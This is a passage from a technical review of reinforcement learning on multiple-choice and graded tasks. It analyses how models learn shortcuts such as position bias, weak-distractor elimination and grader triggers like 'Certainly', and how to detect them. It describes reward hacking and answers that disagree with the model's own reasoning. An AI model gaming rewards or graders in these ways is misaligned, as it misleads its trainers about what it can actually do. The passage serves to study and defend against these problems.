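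Wang, Basu and colleagues tested their claim by replacing GRPO's advantage with one that is the same size for every correct rollout. For a text model with half a billion parameters, this raised average accuracy over GRPO by 4.5 points on four benchmarks with few possible answers and by 0.2 points on four open-answer benchmarks. But the training questions were ordinary mathematics problems, and by their figures a random answer of the right type would be correct on only about 1.5% of them. Even if the model guessed several times better than that, there would have been few lucky guesses to correct for, so something else probably caused most of the gain.

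Guo and colleagues ran a cleaner test, also with text-only models. They trained on two-option questions, where a random guess is right half the time, and varied only the wrong option. On ten-option test questions, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% after training with wrong options it had often chosen and 39.9% after training with ones it had rarely chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 53.2% and 49.4%. They also varied the number of options from two to ten. Models did best when the training questions had as many options as the test questions. If random luck were the main problem, training with ten options should have been best on every test. Options that a model can eliminate without solving the problem seem to do more harm than the guess rate.

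### When a shortcut earns more than reasoning

Consider a model with two ways of answering. On a share x of attempts it uses a shortcut, which is right with probability s. Otherwise it reasons, and is right with probability f, including any lucky guesses after the reasoning fails. Write x as sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training can raise or lower. The average reward is

R = x·s + (1 − x)·f

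The slope of the sigmoid is x(1 − x), so

dR/dz = x(1 − x)(s − f)

Since x(1 − x) is positive whenever the model uses both strategies, the update's direction depends only on whether the shortcut earns more reward than reasoning. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a single question with a 0-or-1 reward and ignoring clipping, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

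Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy without the shortcut is f = 0.40. Suppose also that a cue in the options makes the shortcut correct half the time, so s = 0.50. If the model uses the shortcut on 10% of attempts, the gradient toward it is 0.09 × 0.10 = +0.009, and at 50% it is +0.025. The shortcut therefore spreads faster as the model uses it more, and slows only after it passes half of attempts. Training reward climbs from 0.41 to 0.50, which looks like ordinary progress. On new questions without the cue, where the shortcut does no better than chance, accuracy would fall from about 0.39 to 0.25.

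Without the answer options, the shortcut might be right only 5% of the time. At x = 0.10, the gradient would be 0.09 × (0.05 − 0.40) = −0.0315, more than three times as strong as before and in the opposite direction. Reasoning would also lose its lucky guesses, but even at f = 0.20 it would be right much more often than the shortcut.

Plain guessing among four options has s = 0.25. A model that reasons first and guesses only when it gets stuck can't do worse than that, so plain guessing has no advantage over it. A shortcut can displace this kind of reasoning only if it uses a cue that beats chance, such as a preference for a position that happens to hold more right answers. However, reasoning can do worse than chance when the distractors match common mistakes. If reasoning is sound 10% of the time and otherwise reaches the right option only 10% of the time, f is 0.19, and random guessing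 scores higher. The deceptive distractors that helped in the experiments of Guo and colleagues could therefore favor guessing in a model that mostly fails. Reasoning that often runs out of space before giving an answer can also score below chance.

### Testing the threshold

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive an expected update of the same form and test where it changes sign. In one of their tasks, a text model judges whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns a fixed reward, even when the function has a bug. The answer "buggy" earns more, but only if the model also gives an input that makes the function fail. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a shortcut, and its fixed reward corresponds to s. The expected reward from looking for a failing input, which is the larger reward multiplied by the chance of finding one, corresponds to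 f.

The comparison covered seven conditions across code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The shortcut never took over in runs where f started above s, but it did when f started well below s. On one set of logic puzzles, it took over in both runs with f at 80% of s, the same ratio as 0.40 to 0.50 in the example above.

A shortcut that starts with a small lead can still lose if training improves the model's reasoning before it stops making honest attempts. With f at 95% of s on the same puzzles, the model first drifted towards the shortcut in all four runs. But its success rate on honest attempts rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which put f above s, and the share of honest answers recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, honest attempts earned the same average reward, but the reward was random and didn't depend on whether they were valid. The shortcut won every time.

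The two-strategy formula also treats each question separately, but updates on one question affect others. In the code task, half the programs are correct, and learning to answer "correct" for those made the model give the same answer for buggy ones. When f was 1.25 times s, the model called only 26% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. In a single run without the correct programs, it called 92% of them buggy, though that model later called every correct program buggy too. In multiple-choice training, the model could likewise learn a cue on questions where it works and then use it on others where reasoning would earn more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would shift the threshold for their rewards, so the exact crossing point may differ in a standard run.

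Other studies find the same general pattern. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models come to use the reasoning patterns with higher success rates, while each pattern's success rate often stays about the same. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) compares two copies of a text model whose training differed only in the checker. With a checker that accepted shortcuts, the reward kept rising after performance on a stricter check had levelled off. Using the stricter check as the reward removed the incentive to take shortcuts; in the terms above, it lowered s.

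These experiments all used text, and there is less direct evidence for images. In the run by Jia and colleagues, the share of answers that were correct but unsupported by the reasoning rose from 1.7% to 6.2%. Lucky guesses wouldn't produce this steady rise if they had no net effect on training. The rise suggests that the model had some way of choosing answers that earned more reward than following its written reasoning, although Jia and colleagues don't identify one. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a 32-billion-parameter text model trained on mathematics, which became more likely to produce a correct answer with sound reasoning. Guessing and reading cues earn less reward on open-ended mathematics problems, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and judges.

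### Why filters keep questions that the model can only guess

Trainers often keep only questions whose rollouts include both right and wrong answers. The chance that a group of G rollouts is mixed in this way is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, which the table shows for groups of eight. The last column shows the question's total weight in the update, √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.50. The weight formula comes from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026).

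| Question | Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers that are guesses | Chance of a mixed group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, guessed 2% of the time | 0.02 | 100% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Ten options, guesses only | 0.10 | 100% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Four options, guesses only | 0.25 | 100% | 90% | 0.43 |
| Four options, sound reasoning 10% of the time | 0.325 | 69% | 96% | 0.47 |
| Four options, sound reasoning 40% of the time | 0.55 | 27% | 99% | 0.50 |

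A four-option question that the model can only guess passes such a filter 90% of the time and carries 87% of the maximum weight, so it looks almost the same as one the model can sometimes solve. Sampling more answers doesn't help, since larger groups are even more likely to be mixed. Qwen3-VL's rule of dropping a question when all 16 sampled answers are wrong would remove a pure four-option guess only 1% of the time. DAPO's filter for uniform groups has the same weakness. Both work better on open questions, where guesses are usually all wrong.

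Telling these questions apart takes a second measurement. Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question with the image and 16 without, and compared the success rates. If the image makes no difference, the model is either guessing or using the text. On their plot-reading questions, the average success rate without the image was only 0.3%, so even a few correct answers with the image suggested that the model was using it. Four-option questions would need more samples, because with 16 per condition, a model that guesses at random would still score higher with the image on about 42% of questions.

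## Shortcuts through the answer options

The options of a multiple-choice question can give a model a shortcut, which spreads in training if it earns more reward than the model's reasoning. Suppose someone rewrote the K8 question with the options −1, 4, 60 and 75. A model could rule out 60 and 75 because no plot in the collection has coordinates that large. It could pick −1 because the first option is usually right in that dataset, or because −1 is the only negative number. It could also pick −1 from a rough reading of the plot, since the lowest point is left of centre and no other option fits.

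| Cue | How it earns reward | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One slot holds the right answer more often than the others | Reorder the options and see whether the choice follows the text or the slot |
| Wording and length | Right options are longer or phrased differently from wrong ones | Hide the image and the question and ask for a choice |
| Implausible distractors | Ruling out absurd options improves the odds of a guess | Count how often the model picks each wrong option |
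| Working backwards | A rough estimate, or trying each option in turn, is enough to find the answer | Remove the options and ask for the answer itself |

### Cues in what the options say

A trainer can test for cues in the wording by giving a model the answer options without the image or the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning to choose from the options alone, reached 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of image questions with ten options. Random guessing would give about 10%. With prompting and no fine-tuning, the model scored lower, at 23% on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Reinforcement learning also trains the model, so prompting alone may underestimate how well the model could learn to exploit the options over a long run.

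A script that always picks the longest option can test for a length shortcut without a model. It should score about 25% on a well-made four-option set, and a much higher score would mean that right answers tend to be longer. This check matters most for synthetic questions, since *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* suggests that options written by language models make such shortcuts more common.

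*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, points out that a model given only the answer options can sometimes work out the missing question and then answer it properly. It therefore asks the model to guess the question as well, and a second model judges whether the guess matches the original. *BenchMarker* reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. Working out the question is a weaker justification when the question is about an image. A model that correctly guesses "Which organ does the scan show?" still hasn't seen the scan, so a right answer must come from something other than the picture.

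A model can also answer some image questions from the picture and the options alone, without seeing the question. If only one option names something visible, the model can choose it by matching words to the image. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish vision-language benchmark, includes a test that withholds the question but keeps the image and options. Removing the image would not reveal this shortcut, because the model needs the image to use it.

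Sampling a model's answers can reveal weak distractors. Guo and colleagues measure the strength of a wrong option as its share of the model's wrong answers. If a model makes 20 mistakes on a question and chooses option B in 15 of them, B has a strength of 0.75. An option the model never chooses has a strength of zero and doesn't work as a distractor.

Training on weak distractors can look like fast progress. Guo and colleagues trained text-only models on two-option questions. When the distractor was weak, the share of questions the model got right on every attempt rose quickly, and its responses became shorter. With a strong distractor, that share stayed lower and the responses stayed longer, but the model did better on the ten-option test, as reported earlier. Reward that rises quickly while responses shrink is therefore a reason to inspect the distractors.

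The effect on ordinary test scores can be large. *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) gave text-only medical questions more plausible wrong options. Average accuracy over six datasets fell from 66.7% to 57.1% for one model and from 47.1% to 37.0% for another. These drops suggest that both models had benefited from wrong options that were easy to rule out, although some of the loss could come from new options that are arguably correct.

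Working backwards from the options is harder to classify as a shortcut, because it often uses the image. If a geometry question offers lengths of 3, 7, 12 and 40, a model can estimate the length from the drawing and choose the nearest option. It can also substitute each number into an equation and keep the one that works. Both methods can reach the right answer without the derivation that an open question would require. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the intended task. It does if the trainer wants geometric reasoning, but a trainer of visual recognition may want the model to check each option against a photograph.

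A model can also infer from the options that an answer exists. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on image questions that have no valid answer. On one category of images, GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the time when it had options and 89% of the time when it had none. On another, the rates were 74% and 93%. Training could strengthen the tendency to pick an option anyway, because if one option is always right, a model never earns reward for reporting that the image doesn't show the answer.

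### Training with the answer always at A

The clearest training experiment on option cues concerns position. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models were text-only and the researchers planted the cue, so the experiment shows what can happen under extreme conditions, but not how often it happens in ordinary vision-language training.

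The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote three wrong options for each problem, based on common mistakes. This gave 1,266 training questions and 135 test questions. The team made two otherwise identical versions of the training set, one with the correct option in random positions and one with it always at A. They shuffled the options in the test questions.

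Ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were trained with GRPO on each version. The reward depended on the format and the chosen option, not on the reasoning. Over three training stages, the models first answered with a letter alone, then gave an answer followed by reasoning, and finally reasoned before answering.

Many of the models trained with the correct answer at A learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the shuffled test fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions where it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. After training with the answer at A, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and chose A at close to a normal rate.

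The two-strategy formula from the previous section explains part of this. Always choosing A earned full reward in training, so s = 1, and the push toward it was proportional to 1 − f, where f is the success rate of reasoning. The push would be small for a model that already solves nearly every problem. But Llama 3.1-8B could reach 82% with normal training and still collapsed, so that ability alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses. The first stage may have contributed, since a model that can write only a letter has no room to work out the answer, and its f is probably much lower there than in the final format.

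Some of the collapsed models could still do the mathematics. In one example, a juice box costs $4, a second costs $5 more than the first, and a third costs $7 more than the first. The task was to find how much more the third costs than the second. The biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning reached the right answer but the model chose a wrong option. They used a numeric check to compare the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, and they also had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table shows the average share of test questions with this mismatch for six of the models.

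| Model | Numeric check, shuffled training | Numeric check, always A | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always A | Judge, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
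| Gemma 3-4B | 1.2% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

The two measures give different sizes for the effect, and the gap is largest for Qwen2.5-3B. The numeric check doesn't recognize sound reasoning that ends with some other number, while the judge may be too generous. For the smallest Gemma model, which isn't in the table, the judge reported a mismatch on 31% of questions even after shuffled training. Still, both measures rise sharply for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, so the pattern doesn't depend on which one is used.

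The way GRPO calculates updates may explain why good reasoning can survive. In this dataset, reasoning that reaches the right number never lowers the model's reward. Once every rollout for a question ends in A, all the rewards are equal, so the update does not change the reasoning. The answer letter no longer depends on the reasoning, and the reward does not restore that link.

The preference for A also appeared on questions unlike those in training. On 50 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, covering biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 27% of the time after shuffled training and 77% after biased training. For one run of Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 34% and 82%. The test was small, but changes this large are unlikely to be noise.

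The result was starker on a single question about choosing a career, where one option was earning money by killing people and the other was honest work. With the harmful option at A, the biased Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples, compared with 4% for the original model. With the harmful option at B, the biased model never chose it. The model had therefore learned to prefer a position rather than violence, though a user who saw only the first ordering could easily conclude otherwise. Most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option.

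To test whether the bias could be removed, the team trained the biased models for 200 more GRPO steps on shuffled questions. Some recovered almost completely, including Qwen2.5-3B on the judge's measure in the table. Others remained biased, especially on questions outside the training subject. Two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, and two runs of Llama 3.2-3B did so on 76% and 72%. Someone who tested only on mathematics could therefore conclude too early that retraining had worked.

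Every label in the biased dataset was correct, so counting how often each letter was the right answer would have revealed the problem, but checking the labels one by one would not. Real datasets are rarely this lopsided. If A were right 40% of the time, always choosing A would give an average reward of 0.40 and would displace reasoning only in a model that scores lower than that. A stronger model could still learn to choose A when its reasoning fails, because 0.40 is better than the 0.25 it would average by guessing at random.

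### Position and labels in image questions

A model can also get a perfect score on a visual benchmark from the position of the right answer alone. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to count the blocks in a three-dimensional object shown from two sides. It then gave them the same task with five answer options, where the third was always correct. Accuracy rose by an average of 39 points across 12 open models. Part of that gain could come from having options at all, since the first version had none. But when the researchers removed the images, Gemma4-31B scored 100% by choosing the third option every time.

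That model had not been trained on this layout, so it seems to have already had the preference. If a training set had the same layout, such a model would earn full reward from the first step without using the images. On three other tasks in the benchmark, the right option varies in position, and always choosing the same position scores at most 37% on two of them and 51% on the third.

Other tests show weaker position effects. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), four models answered each two-option question twice, with the labels swapped between the two. They chose the same answer text in 75% to 80% of pairs. Always picking the same letter would give 0%, and picking at random would give 50%. Many of the questions presented conflicting and deliberately degraded evidence, so some of the changed answers probably reflect uncertainty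 more than a preference for a letter.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) measured how strongly Qwen3.5-9B favors one kind of visual cue over another, and found that shuffling the options changed the results only slightly. *SDGBiasBench* (2026) studied whether an older model, InstructBLIP-7B, tends towards optimistic or pessimistic answers about sustainable development. Reordering the options changed the exact proportions, but optimistic answers remained the most common. The tendency to favor options by their position therefore varies between models and tasks, so a trainer can't assume that it is strong in a given model.

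Average accuracy is a poor test for such a habit. In the clinical study described above, shuffling the options changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. But a model that chooses A when unsure gains on questions where shuffling moves the right answer to A and loses on questions where shuffling moves it away from A, and the gains and losses can cancel out. Comparing the model's answers to each question before and after shuffling avoids this problem.

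Counting how often a system chooses each letter can also reveal a bias. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, scored 84% on 50 questions. It chose A eight times, B eight times, C 12 times and D 22 times, though the right answers were probably spread fairly evenly. Because D was also the last option, the counts couldn't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. The team therefore kept the letters in order, moved the option texts between them, and took a majority vote over three orderings. On a separate development set, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%, but the gain came from only two changed answers.

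Shuffling the options doesn't change their labels, which can matter more than the order. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven vision-language models on five datasets with 48 ways of formatting the options. They varied the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label, and the separator between options, and rotated the options to cancel out position effects. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first, with a difference in accuracy of nearly 50 points.

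Much of this instability comes from how models split text into tokens. Some models split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears as a separate token in the question, although the model has to produce it as the answer. Formats with this problem lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by an average of 43 points and LLaVA-OV's by 31, but did not lower Qwen2.5-VL's. Larger models are not consistently more stable. On one benchmark, accuracy varied less across the formats for Qwen2.5-VL-32B than for the 7-billion-parameter version, but it varied more for Gemma-3-27B (5.9 points) than for Gemma-3-4B (3.9 points). GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%.

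If a model handles its label format badly, part of the gain from training could come from getting used to the labels. Testing the model before and after training in several formats, including some it hasn't trained on, would separate this effect from better reading of the images.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Another way to look for shortcuts is to compare a model's written reasoning with its answer, because a model that takes its answer from a cue may write reasoning that supports something else. Huang and colleagues measured this mismatch in a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model trained first to imitate worked examples and then with GRPO on 9,200 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each final answer was consistent with the reasoning before it.

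On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, agreement fell from 85.2% before GRPO to 81.3% after it. On MMVU, which tests expert knowledge about videos, it fell from 82.3% to 79.7%. Human experts also checked 50 responses per benchmark and found that agreement fell from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU. These differences are only three and two responses, so they are weak evidence of a decline.

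Other training runs showed larger increases in mismatch. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) trained a model on visual spatial reasoning for 1,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of inconsistent responses rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In the run by Jia and colleagues, that share rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. Their 3-billion-parameter model started with more correct but inconsistent responses than their 7-billion-parameter model, and the share increased in both.

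Answer options can't explain all of these cases. In one response that Jia and colleagues describe, the model works out that X = −11 but gives 10 as its final answer, with no option letter involved. A correct answer with poor reasoning may also rest on something the model saw but didn't write down. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found that a GRPO-trained model paid more attention to important objects in a video even when its reasoning never mentioned them, and concluded that the training had mainly improved perception. A mismatch between reasoning and answer is therefore a reason to run the option tests, but it isn't enough to identify a shortcut.

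Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, another team's model trained on the much larger Video-R1 collection. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, while only 2.5% had faulty reasoning and a right one. The second, rarer case is the usual concern with outcome rewards, since they can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right letter.

If those figures are accurate, most of the reward's errors penalise sound reasoning. A response with sound reasoning and the wrong letter gets no reward, so GRPO makes its sound steps less likely too. The 18.4% also seems surprisingly high. Video-R1-7B scored 62.9% on MMVU, so about half of its wrong answers would have followed correct reasoning. A lenient judge could have inflated the figure by accepting vague reasoning as correct.

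Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a different balance in *CORA*. They trained four Qwen vision-language models with GRPO and had GPT-5 compare the models' reasoning with their answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual pattern puzzles, the reasoning didn't support the answer in 12.9% of responses where the answer was right and 3.6% where it was wrong, both as shares of all responses. Responses with correct reasoning and a wrong answer must fall within that 3.6%, so they were much rarer on this task than unsupported right answers.

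The most common kind of mismatch therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. It also depends on how mismatch is defined. Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent if the reasoning reaches no clear conclusion, which probably explains why their smallest model was inconsistent on all of its PuzzleVQA responses. On MathVision, they give the 7-billion-parameter model's inconsistency rate as 15.8% in one place, but the inconsistent responses in their breakdown add up to 60.7%. They may have treated cut-off or unreadable responses differently in the two figures. Trainers who track mismatch should report contradictions and missing conclusions separately, and split both by whether the answer was right.

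### Shuffling the options after the reasoning

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning leads to the same answer when the answer options are reordered. The model first reasoned and answered as usual. The researchers then shuffled the options, gave the model the same video and its original reasoning, and asked only for a new answer. The table shows how often the two answers agreed.

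| Benchmark | After imitating worked examples | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% |
| VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% |

GRPO improved stability on all three benchmarks, although on the usual account, rewarding letters should make a model rely on them more. The low scores before GRPO suggest that the model had already learned to rely on letters by imitating worked examples. Huang and colleagues point out that models trained on such examples often end their reasoning with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the options are shuffled, C labels a different option, so a model that copies the letter will give a different answer.

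This makes the result hard to use as a measure of position bias. The old reasoning may name a letter that is now wrong, so the model can follow either the letter or the argument. GRPO might have raised the scores by making the model follow the argument, or just by making it name letters less often in its reasoning. Neither would show that the model interprets the video better. On MMVU, where stability rose by 18 points, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.8%.

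The meaning of the scores also depends on how the researchers compared the two answers, and the paper says only that they must be identical. If they compared the text of the chosen options, a high score is good. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same text would get a low score, because its letter would change whenever that option moved. The rest of the paper suggests that they compared text. It treats higher scores as better, and its ACRE reward, which uses the same shuffle in training, gives the full bonus only when the two answers agree and are both correct. If the reward compared letters, a model could earn that bonus only when the correct option happened to stay in place.

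Even if the test compared option texts, scores of 5.9% and 12.5% would be oddly low. If a shuffle puts four options in random order, a model that repeats its old letter will pick the same text about a quarter of the time. The lower scores could occur if the shuffle usually moved every option to a new slot. A cleaner test would compare option texts, remove any letters from the old reasoning, and report the score of a model that always repeats its first letter. A separate, equally useful test would let the model reason again after each shuffle, to check whether the order of the options affects the reasoning itself.

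## Graders that can be satisfied without solving the task

A model that exploits a cue in the options still has to produce the right letter, but if the grader makes mistakes, a wrong response can earn reward (a false positive) and a right one can earn none (a false negative). The table gives an example of each for the common graders, ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The examples are invented, except for the answer in the last row, which a judge actually accepted.

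| Grader | Wrongly earns reward | Wrongly loses reward |
|---|---|---|
| Letter extraction (right option: C) | "It cannot be C", if the program takes the last letter it finds | "The answer is 7 cm", where 7 cm is option C |
| String or number matching (right answer: −1) | "K8 is at (4, −1)", if the program takes the last number | "Minus one" |
| Keyword check (reference: "a red car beside a hydrant") | "There is no red car beside a hydrant" | "A crimson saloon next to a fireplug" |
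| Format check | A wrong answer inside the required tags | The right answer without the tags |
| Model judge | "A correct number between 0 and 10", for a counting question | A right answer in a form the judge doesn't recognise |

Letter extraction goes wrong because models often put the letter in the middle of a sentence. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a fallback for this in the evaluation code for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the first extraction doesn't find such a letter, the code reads one from the text. This recognizes right answers in odd formats, but a careless version could also pick up a letter that the response rejected, or the "A" in "A triangle has three sides".

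Programs that match numbers and formulas mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader mistakes, most of them on mathematics. When such programs accept an answer to a mathematics problem, they are right at least 99% of the time. But they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. Acceptance also varies greatly with the settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites across four configurations of widely used graders. One of these configurations also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, an error that would be easy to miss in a set of questions about charts.

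The right rule also depends on the task. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University point out that 43 and 43.0 are the same answer in mathematics but not in text transcription. Their grader for charts accepts numbers within a relative tolerance, except for years. With a 5% tolerance, a grader would accept 1950 when the correct answer is 2019.

The GLM-V Team score object location by dividing the number of boxes that overlap enough with the target by the total number of boxes. If the total means the labelled boxes, a model can scatter extra boxes over the image without lowering its score. If it means the model's own boxes, the model can get full marks by boxing only the easiest object. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, mention that the developers of VLM-R1, an earlier vision-language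 model, saw reward hacking in object detection but did not analyse it systematically.

Keyword checks produce both false positives and false negatives because they ignore how the words fit together. Yao and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "i cannot" and "unable to". A correct description of a driver who is "unable to turn left" would therefore count as a refusal.

A format check is harmless as a small addition to an answer check, but it does not test whether the answer is right. When Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on chart questions with a format reward alone, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. A model judge rated the responses worse as training went on. Accuracy could also fall under such a reward, because a wrong answer in the right tags gets the same reward as a right one.

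Models can also satisfy a format without doing what it was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes this in text-only medical multiple choice. One question asked how to treat a man with itchy, watery eyes. The model's reasoning section was a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment, and the model then answered B. In another case, the model put its reasoning outside the required section. Whether these responses count as hacking depends on whether the trainer wanted the reasoning.

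Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty when the reasoning section resembles a phrase that gives the answer away, such as "the correct answer is". They turn the section and each phrase into vectors and use the highest similarity as the penalty if it passes a threshold. Sound reasoning can also end with such a phrase, so this check can wrongly penalize it. Their basic reward also defines no score for a right answer in the wrong format, though it covers the other three combinations of answer and format.

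Model judges handle unusual wording better than rule-based graders, but they accept more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. But another learned grader, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

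Training a better judge can bring back reward hacking, this time by the judge itself. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which trains a model to judge images, warns that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can earn reward by guessing or by following superficial patterns.

### Wrong labels and random mistakes

A wrong label does more damage in multiple choice than in an open question. Rad and colleagues' measure of a grader shows this. The measure, J, is the share of right responses that earn reward minus the share of wrong responses that do.

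With a correct label and exact matching, J is 1. If the label of a four-option question is wrong, no right response earns reward, and about a third of the wrong ones do if the model's errors are spread evenly. J is then about −1/3, so training pushes the model away from the right answer. In an open question, few wrong responses match a wrong label unless the label is a mistake the model often makes, so J is usually close to 0 and the model learns little from the question.

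Zhu and Kang (2026) studied labels of that kind in text-only mathematics. Earlier work had suggested that models could learn almost as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang found correct answers in the supposedly wrong data and rechecked it before training. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels built from a model's mistakes were right. Training on truly wrong labels lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A small share of wrong labels is therefore tolerable in this setting, though wrong multiple-choice labels might do more harm.

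Random grader mistakes are different because they affect right and wrong responses regardless of what the responses contain. Rad and colleagues calculate that, under such mistakes, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. This has the same form as the earlier result for sound and flawed reasoning.

Suppose a grader either rejects 30% of right answers (false negatives) or accepts 30% of wrong ones (false positives), but not both, so that J = 0.7. On a question that the model gets right on 10% of attempts, the gap is 2.7 with false negatives and 1.4 with false positives, compared with 3.3 for a perfect grader. On a question that it gets right on 90% of attempts, the figures for false negatives and false positives swap. False positives therefore weaken the signal most when the model usually fails.

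The programming experiments of Rad and colleagues fit this. At J = 0.3, their model solved 16.0% of problems when most of the grader's mistakes were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with a clean grader. The prediction that such mistakes only slow learning assumes no KL penalty, and real runs may stop before the slower model catches up.

Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, against 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicted slower learning rather than collapse. Gupta and Joshi also report that vision-language models differ widely in how much label corruption they withstand, so a text model's tolerance is a poor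 guide to a vision-language model's.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose a judge accepts every response that starts with a certain phrase, and the model starts only 1% of its responses that way. The judge still scores very well on an ordinary accuracy test. But wrong responses that start with the phrase get the same reward as right ones, so GRPO makes the phrase more likely, and the judge's error rate rises during training. In the two-strategy formula, the phrase is a shortcut with s = 1.

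*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the text models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one kind of mistake at a time to an otherwise perfect grader. Random mistakes generally slowed training but had little effect on final performance. Rejecting right answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

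False positives planted in the grader did lasting harm. When the grader accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic and began their responses with the word. Every response then earned full reward, so learning stopped early. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote text that looked like a program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. The damage increased with the product of how often the model initially used the trigger and the advantage it brought.

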